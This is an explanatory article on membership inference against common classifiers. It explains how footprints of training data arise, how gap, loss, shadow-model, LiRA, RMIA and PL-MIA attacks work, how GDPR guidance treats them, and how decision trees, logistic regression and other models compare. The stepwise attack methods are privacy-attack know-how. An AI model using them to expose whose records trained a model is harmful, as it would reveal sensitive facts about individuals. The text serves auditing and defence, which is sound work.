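# How much common classifiers reveal about their training data

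## What is a data footprint, and how can it be exploited?

A classifier is a program that learns to sort records into categories from examples marked with the right category. Companies use classifiers to flag fraud or predict which customers are about to leave. A data footprint is any trace in the finished classifier's behaviour or stored contents that distinguishes the examples it learned from from other records. Someone who finds such a trace can use it to work out whose data the company used.

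Sadhukhan and Chakraborty (2024), in *Footprints of Data in a Classifier*, use a table of 33,908 insurance customers, each described by 16 features, about one in ten of whom cancelled or failed to renew. Suppose an insurer trains a classifier on a table like this and lets partner firms query it. An analyst at one of these firms has the full details of a woman called Ms Novak. He enters them, and the classifier returns a 99% probability that she will cancel. He then enters people with nearly identical details who he knows never held a policy there, and it returns about 75%. These percentages are hypothetical, but the pattern is common. In their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) describe classifiers that give a record's true category with high confidence if they trained on it and less if they did not. The analyst now has some reason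 to think that Ms Novak was a customer of this insurer, though nobody told him so.

A classifier learns from training records. Developers hold back other records, called test records, to check how well it performs on new data. Each record consists of features (such as age and type of policy) and a label (such as cancelled or stayed). A classifier is overfitted if it performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. The classifier under attack is called the target model. Records in its training set are members, and all others are non-members. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record is a member.

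The attacker must already have the record, and learns only whether it was in the training set. How useful this is depends on the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), give the example of a classifier that helps to choose the dose of a medicine. If all its training records came from patients with one disease, showing that a person's record was among them reveals that the person has the disease.

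### How the classifiers learn

Most classifiers learn by reducing error. Training starts from N records, each with features x and a label y, and from a loss function L, which is large when the classifier's output f(x; θ) is far from the label. The training procedure then looks for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the classifier, that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ))

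The sum covers only the training records, because nobody has data on the whole population. Developers often add a penalty for complicated solutions, which is called regularisation.

Logistic regression, the simplest case, gives each feature one weight, adds up the weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the labels in the training set as probable as possible.

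A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so it can draw far more complicated boundaries between classes. Training goes through the records in small batches, often for tens or hundreds of passes, and adjusts every weight slightly after each batch to lower the loss.

A decision tree is a series of tests on the features, such as whether a customer has held the policy for more than two years. Training picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the records by the result, and repeats this inside each group until every group contains a single class or some limit stops it. A new record follows the tests to one final group, called a leaf, and gets the most common class among the training records there.

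A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the records and chooses each test from a small random set of features, so that the trees differ.

Boosting also combines trees, usually small ones, but builds them in sequence so that each makes up for earlier trees' errors. AdaBoost, an early version, gives more weight to the records that the previous trees got wrong. Gradient boosting, which many people know through the software package XGBoost, fits each new tree to the error that remains in the sum of the earlier trees' predictions.

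K-nearest neighbours does almost no training. It stores the training records. To classify a new record, it finds the k most similar stored records (k might be 5) and takes a vote among their labels.

Naive Bayes uses counts to estimate how common each class is and how each feature varies within it. It then combines these estimates as though the features were independent within each class. For numerical features, the usual version keeps only a mean and a variance per feature and class.

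### What the attacker can see

An attacker may see only the target model's predicted label ("will cancel" or "will stay"). This is enough for some attacks, because the attacker can alter a record little by little and see how much change it takes to flip the label.

Many services also return class probabilities, say 0.93 for cancelling and 0.07 for staying. Hu and colleagues distinguish services that return every probability from those that return only the top few, a distinction that disappears when there are two classes. An attacker who has all the probabilities and knows the true label can compute the loss on the record, which training lowers for members. Shokri and colleagues had this kind of access to their targets, which included models they had built on commercial services from Google and Amazon. Those services did not let customers download a model or find out which learning algorithm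 it used. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack still distinguished members from non-members with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An attacker who has the model file can read everything the classifier stores: the weights of a logistic regression, the tests and leaf contents of a tree, or the training records in k-nearest neighbours. With a neural network, the attacker can also compute the inner layers' outputs for a record and how that record would have shifted the weights. This is usually called white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries.

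Hu and colleagues call attacks that need only the label the most dangerous, in the sense that the most people can carry them out. Having less information gives an attacker no advantage on any particular record, since an attacker with more can ignore the extra. Most attacks also require records from a population similar to the one behind the training data, which the attacker uses to learn how members and non-members of the training set typically look.

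Attackers can try to learn more than membership. Attribute inference means guessing a hidden field of someone's record, such as income, from the other fields and the classifier's output. Property inference means learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of customers who live in one city. Reconstruction means recovering training records that the attacker didn't already have. Some researchers use the term "model inversion" for attribute inference, and others use it for working out what a typical record of some class looks like.

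A successful guess at a hidden field is weak evidence of a footprint, because the guess may rest on a correlation that holds across the whole population. Shokri and colleagues give a medical example. If a model has learned a real correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition to some disease, anyone can use it to guess at the genes of a person they meet, even if the developer never had that person's data. No developer can prevent this and still have a useful model. Shokri and colleagues therefore ask what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else, and membership inference is the most direct test of that.

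### Where the term comes from

Hu and colleagues trace membership inference to Homer and co-authors, who showed that published statistics about a collection of genomes can be enough to tell whether a particular person's genome was in it. Shokri and colleagues later applied the idea to classifiers, and by September 2021 more than a hundred papers had followed.

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty later introduced the word "footprint" for the information about training data that becomes part of a model during training. They treat a clear advantage on training records over test records as the sign of a footprint, and express it as a ratio. The phenomenon was already known, but they add a buyer's point of view. They want to know which classifier leaks least on a given dataset before anyone attacks it, and they suggest that traders in a data marketplace could price datasets by how much the resulting classifiers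 leak.

Their account makes the attacker's job sound easier than it is. They write that an attacker can find out from the prediction for a record whether the record was used in training. A classifier that is right about every training record and about nine in ten new ones has a footprint in their sense, yet a correct prediction for Ms Novak is very weak evidence that her record was used, because most new records get correct predictions too. A small footprint doesn't rule out an attack, either. Hu and colleagues describe attacks that identified particular training records even though the models' accuracy on training and test records differed by less than 1%. Those records had an unusual influence on the model, which an average over the whole dataset hides.

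It is better to define a data footprint as any trace that separates members of the training data from non-members, and exposure as how much an attacker can learn about the training data from that trace.

### Does a footprint breach the right to erasure?

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty also argue that a classifier with a footprint substantially violates the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, because it leaves people's data open to compromise. Under Article 17, people can have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay if one of the listed grounds applies.

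A data footprint does not by itself breach Article 17. The duty to erase arises only when there is a ground for it, such as a person withdrawing consent. The article also concerns personal data, so it applies to a classifier only if the classifier still contains some.

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose main role is to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the legal definition of personal data. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board answered that it does not, and that authorities have to decide case by case. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly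 from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB considers levels of access in this test. Limiting the model's answers is not enough, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model. An insurer therefore does not make its churn model anonymous just by returning bare labels. Authorities may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. The board's list of choices that count in a developer's favour includes regularisation against overfitting and, "crucially", techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the trained model. The board also lists membership inference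 among the attacks that a developer may test against, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only.

The board went further in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), inviting comments until 30 October. Of the draft's three criteria, the most important for classifiers is that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, depends on the data in question, and was not available from general knowledge about the population. Membership in a dataset can be such an inference. In the board's example, somebody analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club's members and works out that Alex is in it, and therefore belongs to the club.

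To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB's draft proposes comparing two versions of the output that the developer produced, one with the person's records and one without them. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from the population at large. A bank that uses patterns in old loans to judge a new applicant has learned nothing from that applicant's own records, so the old loan data can still pass this test. Shokri and colleagues made the same distinction between members of the training set and everybody else.

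Breaking a criterion does not automatically make data personal, but it does call for further analysis. Under the draft, protection has to work for every individual, so an attack can count as successful even if it succeeds against only one. But the attacker also has to know which guesses to trust. In the board's example, someone who infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation, gets one right and cannot tell which one has not carried out a successful attack. A ratio that averages over a whole dataset is a poor measure under both rules. A classifier with almost no gap between training and test accuracy may still reveal one unusual customer with near certainty, while one with a wide gap may offer the attacker only a slight hint about each person.

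Whether a model counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data without names may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone, even if the sender can still do so. The draft guidelines build on this ruling, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Anonymous or not?* (2026). A churn model might then be personal data for the insurer, which has the customer list, but anonymous for a partner firm with no customer records to test on it. The European Commission has proposed writing the essence of the ruling into the GDPR, a change Freshfields did not expect before late 2026 or early 2027.

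## How is the size of a footprint measured?

A developer can measure a footprint by comparing the classifier's performance on training records with its performance on other records, or by attacking the classifier and counting how often the attack succeeds. The comparison takes seconds. Attacks take more work, but the strongest ones reveal footprints that the comparison misses.

### The vulnerability ratio

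Sadhukhan and Chakraborty use the simplest measure, which they call the vulnerability of a classifier on a dataset D:

vul(D) = performance on training records / performance on test records

A ratio of 1 means the classifier does equally well on the training and test data, and a higher ratio means a larger footprint. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the test performance, so it can be higher on difficult datasets.

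Performance can mean accuracy, the share of records that the classifier gets right, but accuracy misleads when one class is rare. In the insurance data, customers who stay outnumber those who leave by 8.55 to 1. Suppose a decision tree recognises every leaver in the training data but only half of the leavers in new data, and never mislabels a customer who stays. Its test accuracy is still about 95%, so the ratio is roughly 1.06. If the developer instead uses recall, the share of leavers that the tree finds, the ratio is 2. For unbalanced data, Sadhukhan and Chakraborty recommend measures that focus on the rare class, such as recall, precision (the share of predicted leavers who leave) or the F1 score, which combines the two.

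### The gap attack

A developer cannot work out from the ratio how many guesses an attacker would get right. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analyses an attack for which this number is easy to calculate. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the classifier predicts its label correctly. If not, the attacker guesses that it was not. This takes one query per record and does not require the classifier's probabilities.

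Suppose the attacker faces equal numbers of members and non-members. Among members, the guess is right whenever the classifier is right, which happens at the rate of its training accuracy. Among non-members, the guess is right whenever the classifier is wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 minus its test accuracy. The attack's accuracy is the average of the two:

½ · train accuracy + ½ · (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + (train accuracy − test accuracy)/2

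The difference in the last bracket is the generalisation gap. With no gap, the attacker does no better than a coin toss, and every two percentage points of gap add one percentage point of attack accuracy.

The vulnerability ratio and the gap attack can rank two classifiers differently. A classifier with a training accuracy of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 0.80 has a ratio of 1.25, and the gap attack is right 60% of the time. A second classifier with accuracies of 0.30 and 0.20 has a higher ratio, 1.5, but the attack is right only 55% of the time. The ratio is higher because it divides by a low test accuracy, while the attack's success depends only on the difference between the two accuracies.

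Yeom and colleagues proved a more general result. Their attacker takes the loss on a record, which is at most B, and guesses "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The attacker's advantage is the share of members correctly identified minus the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. It equals the average difference between the loss on new records and the loss on training records, divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this is the gap attack, and the advantage is exactly the generalisation gap, so it is positive for any overfitted classifier.

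Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* that hiding a classifier's probabilities does not help against the gap attack. They also compared this attack with the more elaborate ones known at the time, using neural networks that classified images, purchases and hospital stays. On every dataset but one, the best attack's margin over random guessing was less than 1.5 times that of the gap attack. The exception was a set of handwritten digits, on which no attack beat random guessing by more than two percentage points.

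### Leaks without a gap

A classifier can reveal whether a record was in its training data even if its generalisation gap is zero. Yeom and colleagues proved this for a dishonest developer who uses secret keys to turn each training record into a scrambled record with a scrambled label, and adds these to the training data. The classifier behaves almost normally on ordinary records. An accomplice who has the keys scrambles a person's record, queries the classifier and checks whether it returns the scrambled label. Each additional key makes a chance match less likely. Image classifiers that Yeom and colleagues trained this way lost very little accuracy.

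An honest developer's classifier can leak information about its training data through its confidence. Suppose a churn classifier gets 90% of records right, whether or not it trained on them. The gap attack, which relies on a difference in accuracy, then does no better than chance. But the classifier might give the true label a probability of 0.99 for a typical member and 0.75 for a typical non-member. It gets both records right, so the difference shows up in the loss but not in the accuracy. For most classifiers that output probabilities, the loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability of its true label, which here is 0.01 for the member and 0.29 for the non-member. Training keeps lowering the loss on records that the classifier already gets right, so its confidence on members can keep rising long after its predicted labels for them have stopped changing.

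Yeom and colleagues turned this into a second attack, in which the attacker guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

### Shadow models

To choose a good threshold, the attacker needs to know how the target treats its own training records, which an outsider normally can't see. Shokri and colleagues had already found a way around this, which is to build imitations of the target:

1. The attacker collects records from a population similar to the one behind the target's training data.
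2. The attacker draws several random samples from them and trains a shadow model on each, if possible with the same kind of classifier as the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from its training sample and with other records, and tags each list of probabilities "in" or "out". The tags are always correct because the attacker chose the samples.
4. For each class, the attacker trains a further classifier that takes such a list and predicts the tag.
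5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question, say Ms Novak's, and feeds the probabilities to the further classifier for her class.

This attack can use patterns that a loss threshold ignores, such as how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes. But it applies the same test to every record in a class. If Ms Novak is a typical customer, any decent churn classifier may assign 99% probability to the correct class for her, whether or not it trained on her record.

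### Which attack is better?

All these attacks can produce a score for each record, and the attacker guesses "member" if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold correctly identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it mislabels as members.

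The area under the curve (AUC) summarises an attack's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that neither AUC nor average accuracy is a good measure of privacy. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is useless.

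The loss attack has a similar weakness in practice. Carlini and colleagues trained a neural network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Its generalisation gap was 8 points, and the loss attack's accuracy was 60%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack mostly identified images that the network had not trained on, which is much less harmful than identifying members.

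They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1%. At that FPR, the loss attack caught no members, while random guessing would catch 0.1% of them.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

To do better, Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which sets a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on samples that include Ms Novak's record (IN models) and half on samples that do not (OUT models). The attacker then checks whether the target model's confidence on her record looks more like that of the IN models or the OUT models.

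The attacker first converts the probability p of the true label to a logit:

φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.75 has a logit of about 1.1, and a probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6. Probabilities tend to bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas their logits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The attacker can therefore describe the IN models' logits with one mean and standard deviation, and the OUT models' logits with another. The score is the height of the IN curve at the target's logit divided by the height of the OUT curve there.

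Suppose the IN models have a mean logit of 4 for Ms Novak, the OUT models have a mean of 1, and both standard deviations are 1. The target gives her true label a probability of 95%, which is a logit of about 3. With equal standard deviations of 1, the logarithm of the ratio is

(3 − 1)²/2 − (3 − 4)²/2 = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

The ratio itself is e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a logit of 3 is 4.5 times as likely if the target trained on her record. For a more typical customer, the IN models might have a mean of 3.5 and the OUT models a mean of 3. The same logit of 3 then gives a log ratio of −0.125, which is slight evidence that this customer was not a member.

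The attacker can train IN models only after choosing a record, so an offline version of the attack uses OUT models alone. It estimates how often a model that was not trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target model. For Ms Novak's record, the target model's confidence is two standard deviations above the OUT mean, and a model trained without her record would be that confident about 2% of the time. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, the offline attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than that of the full version.

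They compared LiRA with earlier attacks using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. One of the earlier attacks sets a separate loss threshold for each record, halfway between the average losses of the IN and OUT models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
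| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Separate thresholds lower the attack's average accuracy but catch many more members at a low false positive rate. Most of LiRA's further gain on CIFAR-10 came from fitting the normal curves and from querying the target with shifted and mirrored copies of each image. LiRA worked as well when the shadow models' training data had no overlap with the target's, and only slightly worse when the attacker guessed a similar but wrong network design. It caught fewer members when the attacker's data came from a different source. LiRA needs only probabilities from the target, so an attacker can use it on boosted trees as well as on neural networks.

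The generalisation gap only partly predicts how exposed a model is to LiRA. Carlini and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 models and found that those with larger gaps tended to be more exposed, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found a better quick check, which is the average loss on test records divided by the average loss on training records. This ratio followed LiRA's success closely, and it can be large even when the accuracy gap looks small. A developer can compute it without running an attack.

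### Comparing the record with outsiders

LiRA works poorly with few shadow models, because the attacker can't estimate two bell curves from a handful of values. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed a cheaper method called RMIA (robust membership inference attack). The attacker divides the target's probability for Ms Novak's true label by the average that shadow models give it. If the target gives 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.76, the result is 1.25. The attacker then does the same for many random people from the population. The score is the share of these people whose result Ms Novak's exceeds by at least a chosen factor γ:

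score(x) = share of random records z for which [p(x)/p̄(x)] / [p(z)/p̄(z)] ≥ γ

Here p is the target's probability and p̄ is the shadow models' average. If γ is 1 and Ms Novak's result is at least as high as that of 99% of the others, her score is 0.99. An attacker who guesses "member" only for scores of 0.99 or above can expect to mislabel about 1% of non-members.

With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's, and its TPR at zero false positives was about ten times as high. For audits of models that are expensive to train, this advantage matters more than a small gain with hundreds of shadow models.

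*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, September 2026) combined the ideas behind LiRA and RMIA. Training on a record usually raises a model's confidence on that record and makes the confidence vary less from one model to the next. LiRA's two curves capture both effects, while RMIA's average mainly captures the first. The new attack, PL-MIA, therefore computes LiRA's log ratio for Ms Novak and for each random outsider, and subtracts each outsider's ratio from hers.

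RMIA counts each comparison as a yes or a no, so a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. PL-MIA instead converts each difference into a p-value, which is the chance that two non-members would differ by at least that much in the same direction. It then averages the following quantity over all comparisons:

tan(π · (0.5 − p))

A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, a p-value of 0.1 contributes about 3, and a p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318, so a few very strong comparisons can outweigh many weak ones. The attacker can also use the same formula to calculate the threshold for a chosen FPR, without extra records. In the experiments, the actual FPR stayed below the chosen one.

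Niu and colleagues tested the attacks on image classifiers with 254 shadow models. On CIFAR-100, at an FPR of 0.01%, PL-MIA identified 16.8% of members, RMIA 12.7% and LiRA 11.6%. On CIFAR-10, PL-MIA identified 4.45% and RMIA 4.35%, a difference far smaller than the variation between target models. The three attacks' AUCs were within about one percentage point of each other on every dataset, so comparing AUCs would not have shown the improvement on CIFAR-100.

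### How rare members are

Even a good attack can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and the analyst tries it on 10,000 people. If half of them were in the training data, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of its accusations are correct. If only one in a hundred was, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, and 9% are correct. The general formula for this precision, where π is the share of members among the candidates, is

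precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The same holds for a single person. Ms Novak's ratio of 4.5 means an 82% chance that she was a member if the analyst initially put the chance at 50%, but only about 4% if he put it at 1%.

A very low false positive rate (FPR) can keep an attack's positive results reliable even when few candidates are members. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 2.2% of members at an FPR of 0.001%. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 96% of those it flagged would be members.

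But an attacker has to find the threshold that gives such a low FPR. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, earlier tests often set it with the target's own records and their true membership, which an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it with shadow models instead, assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, and used targets whose developers had taken ordinary precautions against overfitting. Under these conditions, LiRA's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower values. The precautions also made the target models more accurate, so developers have a reason to take them anyway.

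The attack also flagged different records each time the model was retrained with different random choices. The attack's ranking of records by risk was more stable, although the few records at the very top still changed. A developer who wants to remove the most exposed customers from a training set therefore shouldn't rely on a single run.

### How strong an attacker should one assume?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further and conclude that these attacks are a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. The review comes from the same research group as the LiRA tests, so the two don't confirm each other independently. It covers 13 attacks on neural networks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and checks four conditions:

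- The target is not badly overfitted, meaning that its generalisation gap is at most 10 points. Of the 37 combinations with enough information, 10 passed.
- The target is good enough to deploy, with an accuracy within 5% of the best known result. Of 50 combinations, 12 passed.
- At least 95% of accusations are correct when one candidate in ten is a member. Of all 61 combinations, 16 passed.
- The attack is affordable. Eight of the 13 attacks were too expensive by the review's standard, most of them because they needed two or more additional models.

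No attack met all four conditions at once. For example, LiRA was reliable when it flagged CIFAR-10 images as training data, but the target model's accuracy was 90% when the best known was 99.5%, and the attack needed at least dozens of shadow models.

The review also argues that identifying a member of the training data rarely reveals a secret with certainty. Unless the data covers a whole population, the member might be somebody else with the same known details. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that developers may be giving up accuracy for unnecessary protection, and that legislators could consider relaxing the rules.

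The finding about overfitted targets is useful, because many published success rates come from models that nobody would deploy. The other arguments are weaker for the classifiers that companies use on tables of customers. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so 256 shadow models would take about a day, and a logistic regression on the insurance data trains far faster. A company may also deploy a random forest with a gap of 20 points if it predicts churn better than the alternatives. The argument about somebody else with the same details is weaker when the attacker has a long, detailed record that fits only one person. Membership itself can also be the secret, as the review acknowledges.

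Other researchers deliberately assume a strong attacker. Li and colleagues concede that attackers may not always know the training method and the population, but argue that testing against one who does shows the most that weaker attackers could achieve. Niu and colleagues also let their attacker copy the target's design and training method, which could happen if both sides use the same commercial machine learning service. Carlini and colleagues note that a model may look private only because the attacks on it were weak. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack would have made their CIFAR-10 model seem safe, but LiRA identified 8.4% of its training records.

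It is better to assume a strong attacker when comparing kinds of classifier, because the aim is to find out how much each one reveals under the same conditions. The risk to one insurer's customers also depends on how many candidates there are, what the attacker knows and what the attack costs.

Even the strongest known attack gives only a minimum size for a footprint, because someone may invent a better attack. An upper limit has to come from the training method. Under differential privacy, replacing one training record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attack's TPR on such a classifier can exceed its FPR by at most e^ε − 1. For an ε of 0.1, this is about 10.5 percentage points. Above an ε of about 0.7, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out.

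## What have experiments on several classifiers at once found?

To find out which kind of classifier leaks most, a researcher has to train several kinds on the same records and measure them in the same way. Few researchers have done this, because most papers on membership inference test attacks only on neural networks. The two main comparisons measure different things. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, attacked four kinds of classifier and counted how often the attack was right. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty computed the vulnerability ratio of ten classifiers without attacking any of them.

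### Attacking four kinds of classifier

Truex and colleagues compared decision trees, logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours (with k = 5) and naive Bayes. Hospitals, banks and governments often prefer simple models that people can understand, and these are also the places where membership is most sensitive. The experiments used seven datasets:

- Adult describes 48,842 people by 14 features, such as age and education. The classifier predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.
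- MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 contains the 60,000 small photographs that Carlini and colleagues later used to test LiRA.
- Purchases-10, Purchases-20, Purchases-50 and Purchases-100 contain shopping histories. Each feature records whether a customer bought a certain product. The researchers grouped the customers into 10, 20, 50 or 100 shopping profiles, and the classifier predicts a customer's profile.

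For each dataset, Truex and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 records and ran Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into ten parts and holds out each part in turn, and averaged the results over ten runs. In the main comparison, the attacker used the same kind of classifier as the target, both for the shadow models and for the final guess. The table shows the attack's accuracy in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

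| Dataset | Classes | Decision tree | Logistic regression | K-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 59.9 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| MNIST | 10 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| Purchases-10 | 10 | 82.3 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| Purchases-20 | 20 | 89.0 | 80.5 | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| Purchases-50 | 50 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 59.6 | 53.5 |
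| Purchases-100 | 100 | 95.7 | 90.2 | 62.2 | 57.6 |

Decision trees were the most exposed classifier on every dataset. On Adult, the only dataset of ordinary personal details, they were the only classifier on which the attack beat guessing by more than about one percentage point. Logistic regression was almost unexposed on Adult but nearly as exposed as the trees on Purchases-100. The attack's accuracy against k-nearest neighbours never exceeded 68.3%, and against naive Bayes it stayed close to guessing except on the datasets with the most classes.

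Truex and colleagues don't mention limiting the depth of their trees. Scikit-learn, the software they used, sets no limit by default, so their trees were probably fully grown.

They also published the attack's precision, which is the share of records it labeled as members that really were, alongside figures for neural networks taken from Shokri and colleagues. Precision against neural networks was 93.5% on Purchases-100, slightly above the 92.2% against decision trees, but it was higher against the trees on the other six datasets. On Purchases-10, precision was only 55.0% against neural networks, less than the 64.6% against logistic regression. The two teams did not train on the same samples, so differences of a few points between the neural network figures and the others mean little.

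### Does the attacker need to know the kind of classifier?

Shokri and colleagues had assumed that shadow models should resemble the target, but an outsider who queries an insurer's churn model may not know whether it is a tree or a logistic regression. Truex and colleagues therefore separately varied the kind of target, the kind of shadow model, and the kind of classifier that uses the target's probabilities to guess whether a record was in the training data. They tried four kinds of each, which gives 64 combinations per dataset. For CIFAR-10 they published all 64 results, which cover 16 attacks on each kind of target.

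| Target | Weakest of 16 attacks | Strongest of 16 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 60.5% | 90.5% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| Logistic regression | 50.0% | 67.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 50.0% | 50.6% |

None of the 16 attacks on CIFAR-10 did noticeably better than guessing against naive Bayes, even those that worked well against trees. This removes one doubt about the main comparison, where the attacker also used naive Bayes and the low figures for naive Bayes could have come from a poor attack.

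Truex and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer between kinds of classifier, so an attacker does not need to know which kind the target is. Their main evidence is that results varied less when they fixed the target and changed the attack than when they fixed part of the attack and changed the target. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points with a fixed target, 12.3 with a fixed kind of shadow model and 13.7 with a fixed kind of guessing classifier. On five of the seven datasets, the most accurate attack used shadow models of a different kind from the target.

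The individual results support a weaker conclusion. Mixing kinds of shadow model helped the attacker little. For the most exposed target on each dataset, the best mixture was at most 0.16 points more accurate than using only the target's own kind. Against k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, the gain was about 1.6 points. However, choosing the wrong kind could leave the attack little better than guessing. Against k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 68% to 70% with shadow models of the same kind but 50% to 55% with decision trees. Against logistic regression, it was 61% to 68% with the same kind and 50% to 54% with trees. A likely reason is that a fully grown tree returns a probability of 0 or 1 for almost every record, so an attacker who studies trees learns nothing about the finer differences in other classifiers' probabilities. The average standard deviation for a fixed target is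 also low partly because every attack on naive Bayes fails equally.

Transfer worked best against the trees. With k-nearest neighbours as shadow models, the attack on a tree was still right 82% to 90% of the time. In *SoK*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) ran tests on tabular data and found that attacks became more effective when the attacker used other kinds of model than the target. A developer who audits a classifier knows its kind, so the safest choice is to use shadow models of both that kind and others.

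The attack can also work when the attacker has some of the person's details wrong. Truex and colleagues added random noise to the records that the attacker was asking about, using logistic regression for both the target and the attack. Small amounts of noise barely lowered the attack's accuracy. They compare this to an attacker who knows 90% of someone's details and guesses the rest. Noise in the data for the shadow models lowered accuracy even less. An attacker with limited resources should therefore get Ms Novak's details right before trying to perfect the sample of other customers.

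### Comparing training and test performance

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty covered more kinds of classifier, including random forests, boosting and neural networks. They trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the remaining fifth. They also measured performance on a random half of the training records. The vulnerability ratios in the table below compare performance on those training records with performance on the test data.

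The datasets are the insurance table (Churn) and four others. Contraceptive comes from a survey of 1,473 women in Indonesia, and the classifier predicts their choice of contraception from nine social and economic features. Optdigits contains 5,620 handwritten digits. Body contains the measurements of 13,393 people with a fitness grade, and Customer compares pairs of customer groups by how profitable they were. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty measured performance by accuracy, except on Churn, where they used average precision, which summarises how well the classifier ranks the few customers who leave above those who stay.

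They fixed one setting for each classifier:

- The decision tree had a maximum depth of 10 and considered at most five features at each split.
- The random forest had 100 trees with the same limits.
- XGBoost used trees with a maximum depth of six.
- K-nearest neighbours used five neighbours.
- The shallow neural network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The deep one had eight hidden layers, with 128 neurons in the first and 8 in the last.
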